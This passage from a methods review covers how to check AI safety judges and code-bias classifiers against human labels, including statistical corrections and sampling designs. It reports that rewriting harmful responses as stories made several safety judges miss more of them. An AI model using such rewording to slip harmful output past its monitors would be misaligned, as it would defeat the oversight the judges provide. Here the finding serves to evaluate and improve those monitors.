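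| Llama2-13B | 80% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 7% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 56% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Average of the other five | 61% | 56% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The quality scores come from PyLint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' focus on fairness lowered the quality of their code. But a program that searches for biased conditions will also find none in an incomplete or missing function. People who labelled a sample of these answers could tell a fair function from a missing one.

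A panel of language models cannot replace human annotators. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three models to judge responses after a safety patch, and they were unanimous on only about 22% of them, below the 25% expected if three judges chose between two labels at random.

### Toxicity scores after detoxification

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) is still one of the clearest comparisons of automatic and human labels before and after mitigation, although it studied toxic text and its language models are long out of date. The researchers made a language model less toxic by removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its output and steering its choice of words. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, and used a different classifier for the output filter to keep it separate from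 the measurement.

The methods worked very well by the automatic measure. The model continued each prompt 25 times. For 44% of the non-toxic prompts, the original model wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. The best combinations of methods reduced this to 1%.

Welbl and colleagues collected human labels for 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three annotators for each continuation. They deliberately included many continuations with high automatic scores and corrected the averages for this. The averages agreed well, since versions with lower automatic scores generally had lower human scores too. But as detoxification got stronger, people considered fewer of the individual high-scoring continuations toxic, and after the strongest methods most were false alarms. In one heavily filtered version, 30% of the continuations that Perspective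 scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The classifier also produced a difference between groups that human annotators didn't see. Welbl and colleagues had the models continue tweets in African-American English and tweets in English more typical of white Americans. For 72% of the African-American English tweets and 59% of the others, the original model wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. Annotators rated average toxicity at 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. After filtering, the Perspective figures were 22% and 14%, and the human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and people labelled only 100 continuations per group and model. Still, anyone who reports a separate bias score for each group should check that the difference doesn't come from the labeller.

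### Safety classifiers and judges since 2025

Style alone can change a labeller's error rates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four models that classify responses as harmful or safe. They took 50 harmful and 50 safe responses and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as news and as a story. New human labels matched the original ones on 99% to 100% of the rewritten responses, so the content had hardly changed. Here are the results for the stories:

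| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, as stories | Safe responses flagged, original | Safe responses flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

One response is worth 2 points here, so the smaller changes mean little. The bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

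The same experiment would be easy to run on biased code. Researchers could turn `if` statements into lookup tables, rename variables and add comments, then see whether the classifier's labels stay the same. They could confirm that the function still treats people as before by running both versions on the same inputs, without collecting new human labels.

The least encouraging results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models. On a balanced subset, many of the judges' accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the responses. For plain harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

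These figures are weak evidence of the judges' overall accuracy, because people labelled only responses that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The study is strong evidence that flags can be wrong most of the time, since by the paper's counts people confirmed only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The text gives this as 78%, but the two percentages seem to be swapped.)

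The choice of sample can greatly affect a labeller's score. In Crayton's data, the same program had an F1 score of 0.67 on 550 answers selected to include many difficult cases and 0.92 on the balanced sample. Difficult snippets are useful for finding a labeller's mistakes, but estimating the labeller's accuracy on a new model's code requires a representative sample of that code.

Other recent comparisons are more encouraging. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a Gemini model labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs from a study of seven models. Kappa was 0.83 between Gemini and one person, 0.67 between Gemini and the other, and 0.66 between the two people. One person applied a stricter standard, marking 103 pairs as harmful, compared with 161 for the other person and 163 for Gemini. These figures pool the seven models, so Gemini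 could still do worse on one of them.

*SARSteer* (2025) proposes a defence that makes models with audio input refuse harmful requests, and checks the judge used to measure its benefit. Annotators labelled 500 responses from five models without knowing which were produced with the defence. The judge agreed with them on 91% of the responses (a kappa of 0.81), but it wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed only 3 unsafe ones. Because nearly all the errors were false alarms, the paper argues that it has, if anything, understated the benefit of its defence. That doesn't follow from a table that combines responses with and without the defence, because the measured improvement would be too large if most of the false alarms were on responses without it. Separate tables for the two conditions would show whether the benefit was understated or overstated.

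Replacing an old labeller with a new one also needs care, even if both give similar totals. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that three safety classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses on average, but each was more sensitive to different kinds of harm, and their pairwise kappas were only 0.47 to 0.66.

The human labels can also become outdated. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had new annotators label prompts from an existing safety dataset, and their labels matched the original ones on 72.5% of the prompts. They changed "safe" to "harmful" more often for prompts designed to disguise intent (18.7%) than for other prompts (7.0%). A new classifier that agrees closely with the old labels could be repeating their mistakes.

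People also find some models harder to judge than others. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators rated the harmfulness of responses from eight model releases. They agreed well about GPT-4o and the Qwen models but less about GPT-5 and the Claude Sonnet models. A classifier would probably also agree less with people on the harder models, even if it were just as accurate, so researchers need to measure inter-annotator agreement again for each new model.

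## How many human labels are needed, and can they correct the score?

Every new model needs fresh human labels, so researchers must decide how many to pay for. They can also use those labels to correct a classifier's Code Bias Score (CBS) in two standard ways.

### Human labels without a classifier

Annotators can estimate a bias score on their own by labelling a random sample of a model's code. If they label *m* snippets and the true share of biased snippets is *p*, the standard error of their estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is

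$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With 400 labels and half of the code biased, the standard error of the estimated biased share is 2.5 percentage points. About 95% of such estimates fall within two standard errors, or 5 points, of the true share. At the 20 seconds per label that Liu and colleagues expected in 2023, one person could label 400 snippets in a little over two hours.

Comparing two models takes more labels, because both scores contain errors. To measure the gap between two models to within 5 points, annotators would need to label about 770 snippets from each. Even then, they would detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 1,570 labels per model. A classifier is worth using if it reduces the number of labels needed.

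### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It inverts the straight-line relationship between true and observed rates:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. If it gives one model a CBS of 45%, the corrected score is (0.45 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.50 = 50%. If it gives another model 25%, the corrected score is 10%. The classifier measured a gap of 20 points between the models, but the true gap is 40.

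Researchers must estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which an earlier study measured on only 32 people without HIV. One more false positive among those 32 would have made the corrected prevalence negative.

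The same thing can happen with a model that rarely writes biased code, because false alarms then make up a large part of its score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out how to divide a fixed number of human labels between biased and unbiased snippets. If an accurate classifier flags 10% of the code and makes both kinds of error equally often, researchers should use about nine unbiased snippets for every biased one.

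The formula also becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.75, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 20 points in the corrected rate. When the denominator is exactly zero, the classifier flags biased and unbiased snippets equally often, so its score contains no information about bias.

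A corrected score therefore needs a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* found that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version. In their simulations with 200 human labels, the adjusted interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score, calculated as if the labeller made no mistakes, almost never contained it.

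### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Applied to biased code, their method has four steps:

1. The classifier labels all *N* snippets from a model.
2. People label a random sample of *m* of them.
3. On that sample, researchers subtract the classifier's bias rate from the human one.
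4. They add the difference to the classifier's rate on all the snippets.

Suppose the classifier flags 45% of 10,000 snippets, and people label 400 of them. Only the people find bias in 60 of the 400, and only the classifier finds it in another 40. The people therefore find bias in 20 more snippets than the classifier does, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected score is 50%.

Survey statisticians have long used this calculation under the name "difference estimator". It gives an unbiased estimate of what the annotators would have found in the full set, however bad the classifier is, provided that the sample is random. A bad classifier costs precision instead. If *h* is the human label and *a* the automatic one, each coded as 0 or 1, the standard error is

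$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(h-a)}{m} + \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{N}}$$

The second term is tiny when *N* is large, so the total depends almost entirely on how much *h* − *a* varies. For the classifier with 0.70 and 0.80, the two labels differ on a quarter of the snippets, and the variance of their difference is 0.2475. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.25, so the classifier helps very little.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) tunes the method by giving the classifier a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the classifier, and a weight of 1 gives the standard method. The tuned version is essentially never worse than either. For the classifier with 0.70 and 0.80, the best weight is about one half.

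Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for all of these methods. With 10,000 automatic labels and 400 human ones, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.80, half of code biased | Both 0.95, half of code biased | Both 0.95, 5% of code biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
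| Rogan–Gladen | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the middle column, the accurate classifier halves the standard error. Without it, annotators would need about 1,700 labels to get the error down to 1.2 points. In the last column, the same classifier gives no benefit with the standard method, because it mislabels 5% of the snippets and only 5% are biased. With tuning, the 400 labels give about as much precision as 700 would without the classifier.

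The Rogan–Gladen correction is never the most precise method in the table, and Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples it always has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference. It can easily do worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues give a formula showing that a classifier with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both before the correction can improve on the human labels. At 95%, it does so only if between 6% and 94% of the code is biased. Lee and colleagues also tested how well seven language models predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

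### Can labels from one model correct another model's score?

Reusing one model's labels to correct another model's score would save a lot of money. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both models. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each model, because the difference between human and automatic rates depends on how much of the code is biased. If the classifier puts a second model at 25%, adding the 5-point difference from the example above gives 30%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true rate of 10%.

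Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. But its advantage disappears if the classifier's error rates change, and they probably did in Liu and colleagues' 2023 study. A sensitivity of about 76% and a specificity of about 95% would reproduce the automatic scores of both CodeGen 350M and InCoder 6.7B from their human scores. At those rates, Codex would have scored about 64%, but the classifier gave it 83%. No single pair of error rates comes close to fitting all the models, so one shared correction would make some of the scores worse.

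Fiedler shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
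| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correction with shared error rates more than doubled the error in the raw comparison, and the true value fell well outside its interval. Correction with separate error rates avoided this false precision, but its interval was too wide to be useful. Only the tuned prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, but it overstated the lead threefold.

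On maths questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the judge's error rates didn't differ significantly between them. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in error rates therefore isn't enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

Fiedler recommends that papers report sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and explain whether the models shared any human labels. When the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models, authors should weaken their claims and not pick the estimator with the most favourable result. For biased code, the safest plan is to label a few hundred snippets from every model and use the tuned prediction-powered estimate. This also reveals where the classifier's error rates changed.

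### Drawing the sample

Both the human-only estimate and the prediction-powered one depend on human labels for a random sample of snippets. If annotators label only the snippets that the classifier flagged, they can measure its precision but not how much bias it missed.

The number of prompts matters as well as the number of snippets. In the 2023 data, ten answers to the same prompt were often nearly identical, so 400 snippets from 40 prompts would be much less informative than 400 from different prompts. Labelling one random answer to each of the 392 prompts would cover them all equally.

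A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 5% of snippets are biased, a sample of 400 labeled snippets includes only about 20 biased ones. A classifier that catches 19 of those 20 could have a true sensitivity from 76% to 99%.

Stratified sampling helps with rare kinds of bias. Researchers divide the snippets into groups (strata) and choose how many to label from each. They must group the snippets by something they know before annotators label the code, such as the prompt, the classifier's label or the presence of the word "postcode".

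Suppose that 500 of 10,000 snippets use a postcode. A random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of these. Instead, annotators label 200 from the postcode group and 200 from the rest:

| | Share of all code | Labelled | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a postcode | 5% | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Other code | 95% | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The overall score must weight each group by its share of the code, which gives 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 10% = 12%. Without the weights, the score would be 120 out of 400, or 30%. Anyone who publishes such a dataset should publish the weights too, or later users will calculate the wrong rate.

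With 200 labels, the bias rate for postcode code is accurate to within about 7 points, compared with 22 points for a sample of 20. The tradeoff is a less precise overall score, with a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 1.6.

If only the overall score matters, researchers can divide the code into flagged and unflagged strata and have people label a sample from each in proportion to its size. For the classifier with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.80, which flags 45% of the code, a sample of 400 would contain 180 flagged snippets and 220 others. The estimated score is the share of the 400 that people label biased. Its standard error is about 2.2 points, the same as for the tuned prediction-powered estimate.

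Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend this grouping as a starting point. They used a finer version, with ten groups based on the judge's score, which would also be possible with a classifier that gives a confidence for each snippet. On human judgements of chatbot answers, adding the best correction of the type they tested then reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

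Labelling more answers from some groups than others reduced the error further on some datasets. On others it increased the error, because the judge was confident about answers on which people's labels varied a lot. In a test on 19 question-answering systems, using a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest improved the estimates for 17, but the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu, Zou and colleagues also found that more accurate scores for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best one.

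A correction can also give the automatic labeller a separate weight in each group of examples, as in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024). This helps most when the labeller's accuracy varies between groups. With biased code, the classifier could have a high weight for functions that mention gender and a weight near zero for functions that use postcodes.

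### The alternative annotator test

In the alternative annotator test, researchers compare a classifier with each human annotator in turn. The classifier passes if it does about as well as, or better than, at least half of them.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Caro have each labelled 100 snippets. With Ann left out and the other two as the standard, there are three possible results for each snippet:

- Ann matches more of the others than the classifier does (12 snippets).
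- The classifier matches more of them (10 snippets).
- Ann and the classifier match equally many (78 snippets).

Ties count for both sides, so Ann does at least as well as the classifier on 90% of the snippets, and the classifier does at least as well as Ann on 88%. The classifier counts as beating Ann if a paired *t*-test shows that her 2-point lead is smaller than a margin the researchers chose beforehand.

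Calderon and colleagues used margins of 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, because replacing a more expensive annotator saves more money. They also ran a separate test for each annotator and adjusted for the number of tests. If the figures for Ben and Caro were the same as for Ann, the classifier would fail with the 10-point margin but pass with the 15-point or 20-point margin.

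The test also needs more labels when the margin is smaller. On most of the datasets, the best model began to pass with fewer than 100 items at a margin of 20 points, but needed 100 to 150 at 10 points.

The standard version is a poor choice when bias is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 snippets are biased, the three annotators agree on every label, and the classifier never flags anything. The classifier's CBS would be 0%, but it would pass even with the strictest of these margins because each annotator leads it by only 5 points. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for datasets in which one label is much more common.

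### AltRA-Test

In AltRA-Test, researchers replace one of three human labels on each snippet with the model's label and check how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. Omar and colleagues repeat this 300 times, each time on a new random sample of the labelled snippets, with repeats allowed. The model passes if alpha with its label, plus an allowance, is higher than alpha without it in at least about 95% of the rounds.

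The allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha. If the annotators have an alpha of 0.70, the allowance is 0.03, so the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.67. The allowance is therefore smaller for tasks where people agree more. In the example of the classifier that never flags anything, the human alpha is 1, so the allowance is zero. Replacing one human label per snippet with the classifier's lowers alpha to about 0.48, so the classifier fails.

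Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels and could make the model more or less accurate than the annotators. In the basic version, six annotators each chose among four labels.

| Items | More accurate models that passed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 88% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 98% |

Fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed at any of these sizes. When both tests wrongly accepted the same share of models, AltRA-Test accepted more of the good ones than the alternative annotator test did.

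Labels for biased code have only two possible values, fewer than in this simulation. Omar and colleagues found that tasks with two labels or few annotators per item need more items, so a study of biased code with three annotators should plan for more than 100 snippets.

Passing AltRA-Test means the model agrees with the annotators about as well as another person from the same pool would, but it doesn't mean the pool's labels are good. In the simulations, a model that chose labels at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1.

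A model can also pass overall while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters. In the DICES collection of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all the raters. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Like these tests, corrected scores can't reveal errors that the classifier shares with the annotators. If annotators miss half of the biased snippets because the bias works through a proxy, both corrections will estimate half the true rate. Collecting more labels will narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it.
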